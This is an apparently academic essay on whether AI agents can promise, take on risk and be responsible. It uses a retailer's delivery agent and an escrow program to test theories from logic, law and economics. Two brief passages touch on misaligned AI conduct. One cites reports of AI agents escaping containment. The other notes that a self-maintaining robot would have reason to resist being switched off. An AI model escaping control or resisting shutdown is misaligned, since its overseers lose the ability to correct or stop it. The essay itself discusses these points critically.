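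*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005) summarises and tries to repair several faults that the computer scientist Munindar Singh found in this logic. One is that a persistent goal must concern something the agent believes to be false. A parts retailer's agent that has just shipped a part believes that it has done so, and therefore cannot intend to do the same thing again straight away. Singh also argued that Cohen and Levesque's theorem on when persistent goals come true would make them come true even if the agent never tried to achieve them. Creel adds an operator for expectations to deal with these problems, and points out that the original theory had already been used in industrial robotics and in software for teamwork.

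Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and desire, where Cohen and Levesque had built it out of beliefs and goals. They represent the future as a branching tree, as stit logic does. This lets them define several strategies for keeping an intention. The axiom for the strictest one, blind commitment, is roughly:

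if INTEND(inevitably, eventually p), then inevitably [INTEND(inevitably, eventually p) until BEL(p)].

"Inevitably" means on every branch of the future, and BEL(p) means the agent believes p. The other two strategies add a second way for the intention to end.

| Strategy | The agent keeps the intention until | It learns that the roads are closed until Monday | Another buyer offers double for the part |
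|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or stops believing that success is possible | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has success as a goal | Drops it | Drops it if its goals change |

A blindly committed agent must also keep believing that the part can arrive by Friday, because Rao and Georgeff's other axioms imply that agents believe their intentions are achievable. They prove that such an agent will eventually believe it has succeeded, if no agent holds an intention forever. If all its beliefs are also true, it will succeed. But they concede that the proof never uses their axiom that agents act on their intentions, so the result holds whether or not the agent acts intentionally. A later theorem improves on this by assuming that a single-minded agent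 performs only actions it intends and keeps its relevant beliefs while it does so.

The escrow program counts as blindly committed if we treat its records as beliefs and the correct payment as its goal, because it keeps that goal until it records the payment. But it has few of the properties on Bratman's list. It has no second intention that could conflict with the first, and if the tracking feed goes down, it doesn't try another way to check whether the part arrived.

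Even a more resourceful program would not give the customer everything that a promise does. A single-minded agent drops its goal at midnight on Friday, when delivery by Friday becomes impossible, but that is when her claim to compensation begins. It also drops the goal if it misreads the feed and believes that the part has arrived. If she tells the agent not to bother, it carries on. A defender of these models could add a separate goal of compensating her, or make the first goal depend on her wishes. He could also say, as Creel does of Cohen and Levesque, that the theory was meant as a specification for designing agents. That is a good answer, but it means that promising needs another theory.

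### Owing something to someone

Outsiders also have trouble checking what an agent believes or intends. For this reason, Singh (1999) objected to defining the meaning of agents' messages by the beliefs and intentions behind them, and used social commitments instead. In a later essay, *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh credits the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi with clarifying the idea by drawing on social psychology. For Castelfranchi, a social commitment is one agent's commitment to another, not an individual commitment that several agents happen to share.

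Singh (2008), in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, distinguishes two kinds of commitment that the message "your part will arrive by Friday" might create. In a dialectical commitment, an agent takes a position on a supposed fact, much like the commitments that speakers keep score of in Robert Brandom's account of conversation. In a practical commitment, one agent is obliged to another to bring something about. If the part arrives late, the forecast was wrong if the commitment was only dialectical, whereas someone broke a promise if it was practical.

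Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2015), in *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols*, use a relation with four places for such commitments:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result).

The debtor is committed to the creditor to bring about the result if the condition holds. The courier case contains two of these commitments:

- C(?, customer, she pays by Tuesday, the part arrives by Friday)
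- C(?, customer, she has paid and the part is late, she receives 1,000 dollars)

The parties can then change a commitment by a small set of operations and events.

| Step | What happens | In the case of the delivery promise |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | The commitment begins | The agent's message reaches the customer |
| Detachment | The condition comes true, so the debtor now owes the result unconditionally | The customer pays on Monday |
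| Discharge | The result comes true and ends the commitment | The part arrives by Friday |
| Cancellation | The debtor withdraws | The retailer writes on Thursday that it will not deliver |
| Release | The creditor gives up her claim | The customer says that next week is fine |
| Delegation | Another party takes on the debt | The courier commits itself to the customer |

In the story, the agent's message created the delivery commitment and the customer's payment detached it, but nobody discharged it. The part was late at midnight on Friday, which detached the second commitment, so somebody now owes her 1,000 dollars.

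The parties may disagree about which of these steps have taken place, because messages take time to arrive. If the customer's payment notice is delayed, she thinks the retailer owes her a part while the retailer thinks she has not yet paid. In *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, Chopra and Singh (2009) define the operations and message patterns so that the parties' views of their commitments stay aligned even when they observe different things.

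The question marks are harder to deal with. If we name the retailer's agent as the debtor, every step until the part is late works as it does with the retailer. The agent then breaks the second commitment too, because it has no money, whereas the customer can collect if we name the retailer. The four-place relation can't settle which to name, because it takes the debtor as an input. Baldoni and colleagues treat the parties as principals, meaning the people or organisations that act through computational agents. This is sensible for commerce, but the decision about who can owe things comes from outside the logic.

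Delegation makes that decision more important. If delegating a debt releases the original debtor, the retailer could delegate its debts to a program with no assets and owe nothing. Contract law generally prevents this by requiring the creditor's consent before a new debtor replaces the old one. A modeller can add the same rule, but still has to decide whether a program can replace a debtor at all.

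The escrow program handles the second commitment fairly well. It can record creation when the retailer deposits the money, detachment when Friday ends without a delivery, and discharge when it pays. It cannot record a release, so if the customer tells the retailer that next week is fine, she gets the money anyway. A more serious problem arises if the feed wrongly shows a delivery, because the program then returns the deposit to the retailer. If the program is the debtor, it has no other money, and the customer's claim is worthless. If the retailer is the debtor, the customer still has a good claim, and the program was only a means of payment that failed.

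A defender of the model can reply, as the modellers of blame could, that it need not specify who can take on an obligation, just as a contract form need not name the seller. But if law and custom have to decide who can, the model is not evidence that a machine can or cannot owe anything.

### Tying one's own hands

A customer may know exactly who owes her what and still doubt that she will get it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a study of what makes promises and threats believable, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a party can gain by giving up some of its options or making them less attractive. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, which may persuade the enemy to give way. Schelling observed that the right to be sued is useful for a similar reason, because it lets a company make promises that others will believe.

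Suppose the retailer makes 200 dollars on the order with the cheaper courier and 150 dollars with the safer one. The customer saves 80 dollars by ordering from this retailer instead of a local dealer, but loses 2,000 dollars' worth of work if the part is late. With the lateness rates of 10% and 2%, the average results in dollars are as follows.

| Outcome | Retailer, no penalty | Customer, no penalty | Retailer, 1,000-dollar penalty | Customer, 1,000-dollar penalty |
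|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer goes to the local dealer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Customer orders, retailer uses safer courier | 150 | 40 | 130 | 60 |
| Customer orders, retailer uses cheaper courier | 200 | −120 | 100 | −20 |

Without a penalty, the retailer does better with the cheaper courier once it has the order. The customer can foresee this, so she goes to the local dealer, and a bare promise to use the safer courier should not change her mind. With the penalty, the retailer does better with the safer courier, so she orders from it. The retailer ends up 130 dollars better off by accepting terms that reduce its profit with either courier. Switching to the cheaper courier saves the retailer 50 dollars, but each dollar of the penalty adds 8 cents to the expected cost of switching, so the penalty must exceed 625 dollars to make the safer courier the better choice.

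Yet the penalty in the courier case was 1,000 dollars, and the agent booked the cheaper courier anyway. The retailer bore the penalty but the agent made the choice, and it may have considered only the shipping bill. A penalty makes a promise credible only if whoever chooses takes it into account. The retailer could write the penalty into the agent's instructions, or it could delete the cheaper courier from the agent's list, which removes the option instead of putting a price on it. (How often language models keep promises when breaking them pays is a question for experiments.)

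Escrow is close to an ideal commitment device, since the retailer cannot keep the 1,000 dollars by refusing to pay. But it binds only the retailer, because the program has no option to give up that it would otherwise prefer.

The customer might still object that she wanted the part, not a bet on its arrival. If the safer courier became 100 dollars more expensive than the other, the retailer's better choice in the game-theoretic model would be to go back to the cheaper one and pay the penalty whenever a part was late. The customer would call that breaking a promise. The model fits well with the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's view that a duty to keep a contract means only a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it. On that view, the escrow program gives her everything that a contract could. The view is much less plausible for promises between friends, who would be insulted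 by an offer of damages.

### Promises without obligations

Mark Burgess developed promise theory in the 2000s for software that maintains computers without central control. The theory removes obligation from the concept of a promise. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) reviews it in light of AI agents, using a definition of "agent" broad enough to include cells, people and door handles. A promise is an intention that an agent makes known to others. It constrains only the agent that makes it, and the basic rule is that no agent can make a promise on behalf of another. A second agent can accept the offer in full, in part or not at all, and the first can influence the second only where offer and acceptance overlap.

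By this rule, the retailer's agent could not promise a Friday delivery, because the courier controlled the driving. Burgess works through a similar case, an online order that a separate firm delivers. The seller can promise the goods only on condition that the delivery firm promises to carry them. In the full arrangement, each of the three parties makes promises to the other two, and the customer promises to accept what they offer. The number of promises grows with the square of the number of intermediaries, so people often rely on trust instead. In Burgess's equation for trust, the receiver's doubts about a promise equal the effort the receiver spends on checking plus the risk it accepts.

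Burgess also defends the Downstream Principle, which gives the receiver of a promise the final power over the outcome. If a supplier fails, the customer's own policy is to blame, because she could have arranged a second supplier. He means causal responsibility here. He regards moral responsibility as a human judgement about good or bad intent, which he says can be formalised only as a norm or in law.

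Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, applies the principle to AI agents after reports that some had escaped their containment. He separates the agent, a program that coordinates the work, from the language model it consults. The model is responsible for accepting and responding to a prompt. The agent is responsible for acting on the response, however inappropriate, because the agent could have rejected it. The end user has the final responsibility for using the service at all, but Burgess also gives the agent's owner "ultimate responsibility" for it.

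The owner's responsibility depends on both the Downstream Principle and the additional claim that programs get their intended behaviour from their owners. The principle alone is not enough, because the customer is further downstream than the owner. Burgess thinks intended behaviour will become harder to trace to owners as agents combine parts from many vendors. He imagines people treating an AI agent first as an artefact, then as a minor, and only later as a responsible individual.

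The escrow program follows Burgess's basic rule better than the retailer's agent does, since it promises only its own payment and nothing about the courier. But if a false entry in the feed costs the customer her 1,000 dollars, the Downstream Principle makes her responsible for having relied on the program. This seems to be the reverse of how ordinary promising works. She relied on the retailer's promise partly to avoid ordering a second part elsewhere. If she needs a backup anyway, the promise gave her little more than information about the retailer's plans. Burgess would answer that guarantees are impossible and that customers who remember this make better arrangements. That is good advice for engineers, but a customer who ignores it can still have a fair complaint against the retailer.

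### Commitment as adapting under pressure

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, returns to persistence but proposes a test that researchers can run without first finding beliefs and intentions inside a neural network, because he thinks current methods for finding them are inadequate. A system performs resource-optimally if it pursues a goal with the best strategy available within its constraints, such as limits on memory or time. The experimenter tightens or loosens these constraints. If the system adapts and its performance remains optimal, it has what Fleig-Goldstein calls a meta-reflective capacity toward the goal. He argues that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for a normative commitment to that goal.

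We can measure the strength of a commitment by the constraints under which the system stops performing optimally. Suppose one vegan eats meat only when she is starving, while another also eats it when refusing would be awkward. The first has the stronger commitment, because everything that defeats hers also defeats the other's, but not vice versa. A third vegan who gives in only to awkwardness cannot be ranked against the first, so the measure gives a partial ordering of commitments rather than a score.

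To test the retailer's agent, an engineer could remove its usual courier, cut its planning time, or tell it falsely that no courier works on Fridays. If the agent still found the best available way to deliver on time, it would have some commitment to doing so. The agent in the story chose the less punctual courier when the more punctual one was available, which suggests that if it was committed to anything, it was to keeping shipping bills low.

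Fleig-Goldstein thinks that language models already have limited commitments to norms of rationality. When a user insisted that 3 + 3 is 7, GPT-3 often gave in, whereas GPT-4 kept to the right answer. But he also describes image generators that apologised for drawing an elephant in a room that was supposed to have none, then drew another. He says more recent models do better on such cases but have similar problems. The arithmetic example is weak evidence for a commitment, since one correct refusal shows little about what the model would do under other kinds of pressure.

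His account also implies that very simple things can have commitments. He accepts that a smart toaster is committed to toasting if it goes to the bread box when it is empty, and orders bread online when the box is empty too. This seems to conflict with his starting point, the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami's idea that a committed person must be prepared to criticise herself, or accept criticism, when she falls short, because the toaster is not prepared to do either. Fleig-Goldstein replies that the toaster's commitment is very weak and does not make it responsible. To be responsible, a system needs commitments to the relevant norms that are strong enough to fail only under constraints we would excuse or forgive. He adds that a sincere apology depends on recognising an error as an error, which requires meta-reflection. On this account, the toaster differs from a person in degree, but it is not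 obvious that a toaster which overcame more and more obstacles would ever understand that it had let somebody down.

By this test, the escrow program has almost no commitment to paying the right party. If someone cuts off the tracking feed, it pays the customer even if her part arrived on time, and if someone forges the feed, it gives the money back to the retailer. It never changes its strategy. But this rigidity is also why the customer can rely on it, since the retailer cannot get it to wait until Monday. Fleig-Goldstein could answer that the program merely conforms to a rule, and that a committed agent would have phoned the courier when the feed looked wrong. The customer might well prefer such an agent if it were as resourceful in protecting her money as the retailer's.

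## Risk as a number and risk as something an agent takes on

The escrow deposit reassures the customer because the retailer could lose it. A figure for that possible loss leaves out most of what people mean when they say that somebody took a risk. Risk looks easier to formalise than promising because risk analysts can produce such a figure without mentioning the retailer.

### Expected loss and the worst cases

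To find an expected loss, we multiply each possible loss by its probability and add the results:

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

The retailer loses 1,000 dollars if the part is late and nothing if it is on time. Its expected loss is 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 dollars with the cheaper courier and 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 dollars with the safer one. The safer courier costs 50 dollars more, which brings its total to 70 dollars, compared with 100 for the cheaper one.

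An average can hide a rare disaster. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100,000 dollars also has an expected loss of 100 dollars, but it could bankrupt a small retailer. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, measures such dangers by averaging only the worst outcomes, which at the 95% level are the worst 5% of cases. The cheaper courier is late 10% of the time, so all of its worst 5% are late deliveries and its CVaR is 1,000 dollars. The safer courier is late 2% of the time, so two-fifths of its worst 5% are late and its CVaR is 400 dollars, or 450 including its higher price.

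| Average over | Cheaper courier | Safer courier, including the extra 50 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| All cases (expected loss) | 100 | 70 |
| The worst 10% | 1,000 | 250 |
| The worst 5% | 1,000 | 450 |
| The worst 1% | 1,000 | 1,050 |

In the last row, which covers the worst 1% of cases, both couriers are late and the safer one also costs more, so a retailer that looked only at these cases would book the less punctual one. Someone has to choose how much of the tail to count, as with N in the blame formula.

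These figures depend only on the amounts and probabilities, not on who pays. The cheaper booking would still have an expected loss of 100 dollars if the courier had agreed to cover the penalty or if the agent paid it from a digital wallet.

A modeller can represent who bears the risk by keeping a separate account for each party, and this changes the results. Suppose again that a late part costs the customer 2,000 dollars' worth of work. The retailer pays her a penalty of 1,000 dollars, so each of them loses 1,000. The penalty cancels out when we add their accounts, because it only moves money between them. Their joint expected loss is 200 dollars with the cheaper courier and 40 with the safer one. The safer courier therefore saves the two of them 160 dollars, although the retailer's own account shows a saving of only 80. But the modeller has to specify whose account each one is, just as with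 the debtor of a commitment.

### Pricing, exposure and acceptance

Saying that an AI agent "takes a risk" could mean that it counts the possible loss among the figures it tries to minimise, which we can call pricing. It could also mean that the agent is exposed to the loss, or that it knowingly accepts the loss. These last two together make up an assumed risk.

Estimating a risk, being exposed to it and accepting it can each occur without the others. An insurer's software prices thousands of possible losses without bearing any of them. A customer can be exposed to a delay without having accepted that risk. A penniless man who guarantees his friend's debt has accepted a loss that will fall on the lender if the friend defaults.

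Writing the penalty into the agent's instructions would only price the risk. To be exposed to the risk, the agent must have something it can lose. Acceptance of risk is harder to define, but judges have a lot of experience in deciding whether it has occurred.

### What acceptance requires in law

A defendant who has negligently injured someone can sometimes avoid paying damages by showing that the victim accepted the risk. This defence is called assumption of risk in American law and *volenti non fit injuria* (roughly, "no wrong is done to one who consents") in English law. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 496A* (1965), part of an influential summary of American law, illustrates it with a man who recklessly sets off fireworks in public. One spectator knows the danger and comes closer to enjoy the show. Another fails to notice the danger, though a careful person would have seen it. A rocket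 injures both, but only the second spectator can recover damages. The test is subjective because it depends on what the victim actually knew and appreciated, not on what he should have known.

The Illinois Courts' *Assumption of Risk*, a set of instructions for juries, applies a similar test to dangers inherent in a job or contract. The defendant must prove that the plaintiff actually knew of the danger, understood its nature and extent, and faced it voluntarily. The knowledge must be specific. A housekeeper who tripped on a rug she knew to be dangerous had assumed that risk, but one who fell after stepping on a dog's toy had not. A plaintiff cannot plead ignorance of an obvious danger, so juries need not take his word for what he knew.

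English law has become stricter about when someone counts as having accepted a risk. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), where a learner driver injured her instructor, Lord Denning said that neither knowledge of a risk nor willingness to take it is enough. The injured person must have agreed to waive any claim for negligence. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a consumer has not voluntarily accepted a risk merely because she knew about, or agreed to, a term that limits a trader's liability for negligence.

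Accepting a risk is also different from consenting to the harm. In *Rethinking Risk-Taking*, Gardner (2023) discusses a passenger who flew with a drunken pilot and was held to have accepted the risk of injury, though he would hardly have agreed to let the pilot injure him in a crash. Gardner wants to abolish the defence that the injured person accepted the risk, partly because people with few choices are more likely to accept dangerous work. She quotes a judge who said in 1888 that a worker's "poverty, not his will" had accepted the risk. Under the Illinois rules, by contrast, economic pressure alone does not make a choice involuntary.

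These rules determine when a victim loses a claim, so they don't apply directly to a retailer that offers to pay a penalty. But they show that accepting a risk involves much more than being exposed to it. Someone who accepts a risk knows about the particular danger, understands how bad it could be and has a real chance to refuse.

If the retailer's agent has the 10% late rate and the penalty in its records, it has something like knowledge of the risk, but it is harder to tell whether it appreciates that risk. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, points out that an agent may run a red light because it doesn't know the rule, or because it knows the rule and prefers to take the chance. The behaviour is the same, so he argues that we need access to the agent's knowledge and reasoning to tell which. The cheap booking could likewise reflect either ignorance of the risk or a choice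 to take it.

Sifakis's requirement seems too strict, since juries routinely infer what people knew without access to their reasoning. Unlike a jury, an engineer can rerun the booking with a penalty of 10 dollars and then of 10,000. If the agent switches couriers, the penalty affected its decision. But this would show only that the agent priced the risk, not that it assumed it, because it had no legal claim to waive and may have had no way to turn down the job. If it also printed "I accept the risk", that would be weaker evidence than a consumer's signature, which the British statute already treats as insufficient by itself.

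*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) raises a similar problem about the law of agency, which covers relationships where one party acts for another. Such a relationship requires the consent of both parties, and LLM agents do not give it. Their providers may therefore face liabilities they never considered, and may resist them because they cannot predict how customers will use the agents. The paper recommends that providers and users divide the liability by contract, which at least puts the risk on parties that can accept it.

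### A party with little to lose

Even when the law places a loss on someone, that party may be unable to pay. Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof. The economist Steven Shavell analysed what this does to people's behaviour. As Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains, an injurer with 30,000 dollars will treat a liability of 100,000 dollars as if it were only 30,000, because that is the most he can lose. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes the injurer's total expected cost as

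x + p(x) × min(y, h),

where x is what he spends on care, p(x) is the probability of harm given that care, y is his assets and h is the harm. A party that could always pay in full would face x + p(x) × h instead.

In the courier case, taking care means spending 50 dollars more on the safer courier, and h is the 1,000-dollar penalty.

| Assets of the party that owes the penalty | Expected loss, cheaper courier | Expected loss, safer courier | Saving from the safer courier | Choice |
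|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Cheaper |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 8 | Cheaper |
| 625 | 62.50 | 12.50 | 50 | Either |
| 1,000 or more | 100 | 20 | 80 | Safer |

A party that can pay the full 1,000 dollars spends 50 to save 80. A party with only 100 dollars would spend 50 to save 8, so it books the cheaper courier and leaves the customer with most of the risk. The break-even point of 625 dollars equals the smallest effective penalty in the game between the retailer and the customer, because a party that can pay only part of a penalty has the same incentive as one facing a smaller penalty.

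These numbers hold only if the 50 dollars comes from outside the party's assets. Shavell notes that when care costs money, paying for it leaves the party with less to lose, which lowers the effective cost of care. After paying for the safer courier, the party with 100 dollars has only 50 left to lose, so its expected loss falls by 9 dollars instead of 8. The break-even level of assets falls to 612.50 dollars.

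Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a party that takes proper care owes nothing. Suppose the penalty were due only if the part was late and the retailer had used the cheaper courier. Choosing the safer courier would remove the retailer's whole expected loss, so any retailer with more than 500 dollars would choose it.

An agent with no assets saves nothing by being careful. In Shavell's model, even a million-dollar penalty would give it no reason to spend a cent more on the courier, and the customer would collect nothing. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that legal personhood for AI could leave injured people "pursuing empty remedies against assetless AI defendants" while the companies that profit escape liability. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes the same problem in human businesses, since young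 companies that sell AI legal services often have little money and limit their liability in their terms.

But Shavell's model assumes that a party tries to keep its money, which a software agent need not do. An agent with no assets would still book the safer courier if it followed an instruction to count the penalty as a cost. An agent with 50,000 dollars in a wallet would book the cheaper one if its only goal was a low shipping bill. Pricing and exposure usually go together in people because most people care what happens to their savings, but an engineer can set them separately in a machine. Pricing affects which courier the agent books, and exposure affects whether the customer gets paid.

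### Bonds, insurance and staked funds

One remedy is to require a bond, a deposit that the customer can claim. If a retailer must deposit 1,000 dollars before it can offer the penalty, it will take the full saving of 80 dollars into account when it chooses a courier. A bond of 650 dollars would also make the safer courier worthwhile, but it would leave the customer 350 dollars short if the part was late.

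Bonds exclude some parties who ought to take part, a drawback that Shavell analyses at length. A one-person business with 100 dollars could pay for the safer courier and cover the 20 dollars of expected loss, but it couldn't post a 1,000-dollar bond.

Compulsory insurance would let this business enter the market. If the insurer can see which courier the business uses, a fair premium is 20 dollars with the safer courier and 100 with the cheaper one. The business would then choose the safer courier, at a total cost of 70 dollars. Without insurance, the cheaper courier has an expected cost to the business of only 10 dollars, so it would not buy this insurance voluntarily. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which discusses insurance for developers of frontier AI, concludes that judgment-proof companies need a mandate for the same reason. It cites strong evidence of the judgment-proof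 effect in environmental liability, and some evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

If the insurer can't see which courier the business uses, insurance makes things worse. The premium is the same either way and the insurer pays the penalty, so a business with full cover has no financial reason to spend the extra 50 dollars, and even a rich retailer that used to book the safer courier would switch. An insurer can check the records of an agent's bookings, but it is harder to check how well a developer tested the agent. Shavell similarly worried that insurers could not tell how well a nuclear power company trained its operators.

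In some blockchain systems, participants stake funds, which they lock up and lose if they break the rules. A retailer's agent could stake 1,000 dollars on every delivery promise. This stake is a bond, and who bears the risk depends on who owns the money. If the retailer provided it and gets it back when the delivery arrives on time, the retailer bears the risk and the agent only holds the funds, as the escrow program did.

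The agent's position would change if it acted through a company with its own assets, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes. But that proposal also favours limited liability for the company's owners, so a retailer that put only 100 dollars into such a company would again save only 8 dollars by spending 50.

### Whether a penalty is a loss to the machine

Suppose engineers train the agent by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system so that actions with higher scores become more likely. They subtract 1,000 points whenever a part is late. We cannot tell from the score alone that the agent loses something each time. If the engineers add 2,000 points to every delivery, a late part earns 1,000 points and a punctual one earns 2,000. The penalty has become a smaller reward, but an agent that maximises its average score per delivery will book the same couriers.

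Economists can shift the utility numbers they assign to people in the same way, so this objection does not apply only to machines. A customer who loses a day's work is worse off whatever numbers an economist uses. People disagree about whether anything comparable is true of the agent.

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that living things have something at stake because they must continually exchange matter with their surroundings or die. A torpedo that corrects its own course serves only its makers' purpose. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo added in 2005 that self-maintenance is not enough, because a system that simply survives or fails cannot treat one condition as worse than another. It must also be able to detect that it is approaching the limits of survival and move away from them.

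Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio turned a similar idea into an engineering proposal in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They suggested building robots from soft, vulnerable materials with many sensors, and making them regulate their internal conditions to survive. Such a robot would have something to lose when its body was in danger.

By this standard the retailer's agent loses nothing when its score falls, because it does nothing to keep itself going. Its survival depends on the parts arriving on time only if the retailer decides to delete agents that perform badly. Even a robot of Man and Damasio's kind would have no stake in the customer's spare part unless someone connected its power supply to the delivery record. That would also give the robot a reason to resist being switched off, a drawback that seems to outweigh the benefit of punctual deliveries.

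Companies are an obvious counterexample to the idea that only self-maintaining beings can bear a risk. A company has no metabolism and feels nothing, yet when the retailer pays the customer 1,000 dollars, the retailer has less money and its creditors have less to collect. A follower of Jonas could say that the company's loss is shorthand for the losses of its owners, workers and creditors, who do have lives to maintain. This reply is convincing for a family business but less so for a charitable foundation that has no owners, although the people the foundation helps may still lose out.

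Sifakis says that responsibility requires, among other things, the ability to bear the consequences of one's actions, and that current AI systems lack this ability. He adds that it makes no sense to put a machine in jail. Courts cannot jail a company either, but they can fine it. His framework includes "always maintaining a positive bank account balance" as an example of a goal an agent might have. An agent that had this goal and legally owned its account would factor the possible cost of a fine into its decisions and would lose its own money if fined.

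An agent needs only to own money to pay the customer, and a metabolism would add nothing. But ownership is not enough for a punishment that is meant to hurt, or for the vulnerability to blame that some philosophers consider essential to responsibility. The comparison with companies also doesn't show that a machine could accept a risk, because a company does so through managers who understand the odds and the terms. An agent that owned 1,000 dollars but had no such managers would have to understand the risk itself. Otherwise, only whoever gave it the money would have knowingly accepted the risk.

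## Arguments that formal models leave out the agent's own standpoint

An engineer could record everything the retailer's agent computes about a risk and still not know whether the agent accepted it. Some philosophers think the same is true of people, because no outside description can capture what it is to be responsible, to decide or to be under an obligation. Their arguments draw on the excuses people offer, the difference between deciding and predicting, and the difference between a model and what it models.

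### Hart on excuses

In a 1949 essay, Hart argued that the sentence "he did it" mainly ascribes responsibility rather than describing what happened. Suppose we see Smith hit a woman and say that he hit her. We then learn that she got in his way while he was hammering in a nail, or that a bully forced him. We would no longer say "he did it" without qualification, although the blow landed just as we saw it. Hart inferred that our first remark had ascribed responsibility to Smith as well as reporting the blow, and that the new facts defeated the ascription.

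He took the idea from contract law. A student may learn that a contract needs two parties, an offer, an acceptance and something given in return, but she must also learn what can follow the word "unless". Hart called such concepts defeasible, a word that lawyers used for a property right that ends if a certain event occurs. His argument comes to this:

1. "He did it" mainly ascribes responsibility, as a verdict does, and does not state a fact.
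2. An excuse can defeat the ascription even though the facts that first supported it still stand.
3. Nobody can list all the possible excuses in advance.
4. So no set of necessary and sufficient conditions settles when someone is responsible for an act.

If this is right, it is a problem for every formula for blame, because each one calculates blame from variables that a modeller has already chosen.

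Geach (1960), in *Ascriptivism*, attacked the first premise by pointing out that hundreds of our intentional acts raise no question of blame or excuse. He also told a story about a man who fell out of a coconut palm and broke a bystander's neck. The victim's brother demanded the man's life, so the chief told the brother to climb the palm and fall on the man, but the brother declined. He may still have held the man responsible, but he clearly knew the difference between falling on someone by accident and doing it on purpose.

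Geach's main objection is about logic. Consider this inference:

- If the manager chose the cheap courier on purpose, she owes the customer an explanation.
- The manager chose the cheap courier on purpose.
- So she owes the customer an explanation.

Someone who says the "if" sentence accuses nobody, because it leaves open what the manager did. But the inference is valid only if "chose the cheap courier on purpose" means the same thing both times, so its meaning can't be the act of accusing someone. Geach preferred the view that when we ascribe an act to a person, we describe how it was caused, by saying that the person knowingly brought it about.

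Hart accepted the criticism and refused to reprint his essay. Duarte d'Almeida (2016), in *Geach and Ascriptivism*, thinks Hart conceded too much. Hart had made the same argument about contracts without claiming that judges are doing something other than describing when they find that a contract exists. The point about excuses therefore never depended on the first premise, and Geach's objection does not affect it. Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, reports that even Hart's critics found defeasibility the most agreeable part of the essay.

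### A logic for "unless"

Logicians have since formalised defeasibility. In ordinary logic, a new premise can never remove a conclusion, so a single unforeseen excuse would contradict the rule it qualifies. Defeasible logic drops this restriction. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) defines a defeasible theory as a set of facts, a set of rules and a relation over the rules, which logicians use to record which rule prevails when two conflict. The retailer's penalty might need three rules:

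- **r1:** If the part is late, the retailer owes the customer 1,000 dollars.
- **r2:** If the customer gave the wrong address, the retailer does not owe her the money. (This prevails over r1.)
- **r3:** If the retailer noticed the wrong address before shipping, it owes her the money after all. (This prevails over r2.)

A conclusion follows if some rule supports it and every applicable rule against it loses to a stronger applicable rule on its own side.

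| Known facts | Rules that apply | Does the retailer owe 1,000 dollars? |
|---|---|---|
| The part is late | r1 | Yes |
| The part is late, and the customer gave the wrong address | r1, r2 | No |
| As above, and the retailer noticed the mistake before shipping | r1, r2, r3 | Yes |

Anyone can add a fourth rule without rewriting these three, which answers much of Hart's argument. Taken alone, the three rules give necessary and sufficient conditions: the retailer owes the money exactly when the part is late and either the address was right or the retailer noticed that it was wrong. Hart's conclusion is therefore false of any finished list of rules. It may still be true of the practice of excusing people, because courts keep adding to the list. Next year a court might excuse a retailer because hackers diverted the courier's vans. The modeller could add that rule, but could not have known from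 the logic to include it beforehand.

This is a real limit on formal definitions, but it is not specific to responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives Roderick Chisholm's example of a person who presumes that something is red because it looks red, then learns that the room is lit only by red light. John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* adds that we constantly presume that what was true a moment ago is still true. Nobody can list everything that might defeat these presumptions either, yet few people conclude that perception has no third-person model. Prakken and Sartor's *Law and Logic* (2015) treats the law as a rich test bed for logic-based AI, which would be odd if open-ended exceptions made the law impossible to model in logic.

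The argument also has little to do with the agent's own standpoint. A jury can establish the facts about Smith's hammer and the bully from outside, sometimes more reliably than Smith can.

### Deciding and predicting

Elizabeth Anscombe came closer to the agent's own standpoint in *Intention* (1957). She imagined a man shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical, but they fail in different ways if they don't match what is in the basket. If both say "butter" and the man bought margarine, the detective should correct his record, but the man made his mistake in the shop and can't put it right by changing his list.

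An intention is like the shopping list in Anscombe's example, because when a person's actions don match it, the mistake is in the actions. Anscombe also held that we know our own intentional actions without observing ourselves or inferring what we are doing. A shipping manager who says "I'm going to book the safer courier" knows this because she has decided to do it, not because she has studied her past bookings.

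Richard Moran developed the contrast in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), using an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. A gambler sincerely resolved yesterday to quit and is now at the tables. If he treats his resolution as a psychological fact about himself, it gives him no assurance, because it will last only if he keeps to it. He has to decide again, and he can't do that by consulting evidence about his character.

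An argument against third-person models then runs as follows:

1. A person deciding what to do considers the reasons for and against doing it.
2. A person predicting what someone will do considers the evidence that she will do it.
3. The two can reach different answers about the same act, and both can be reasonable.
4. A third-person model gives only predictions.
5. So a third-person model leaves out the answer that the agent reaches by deciding.

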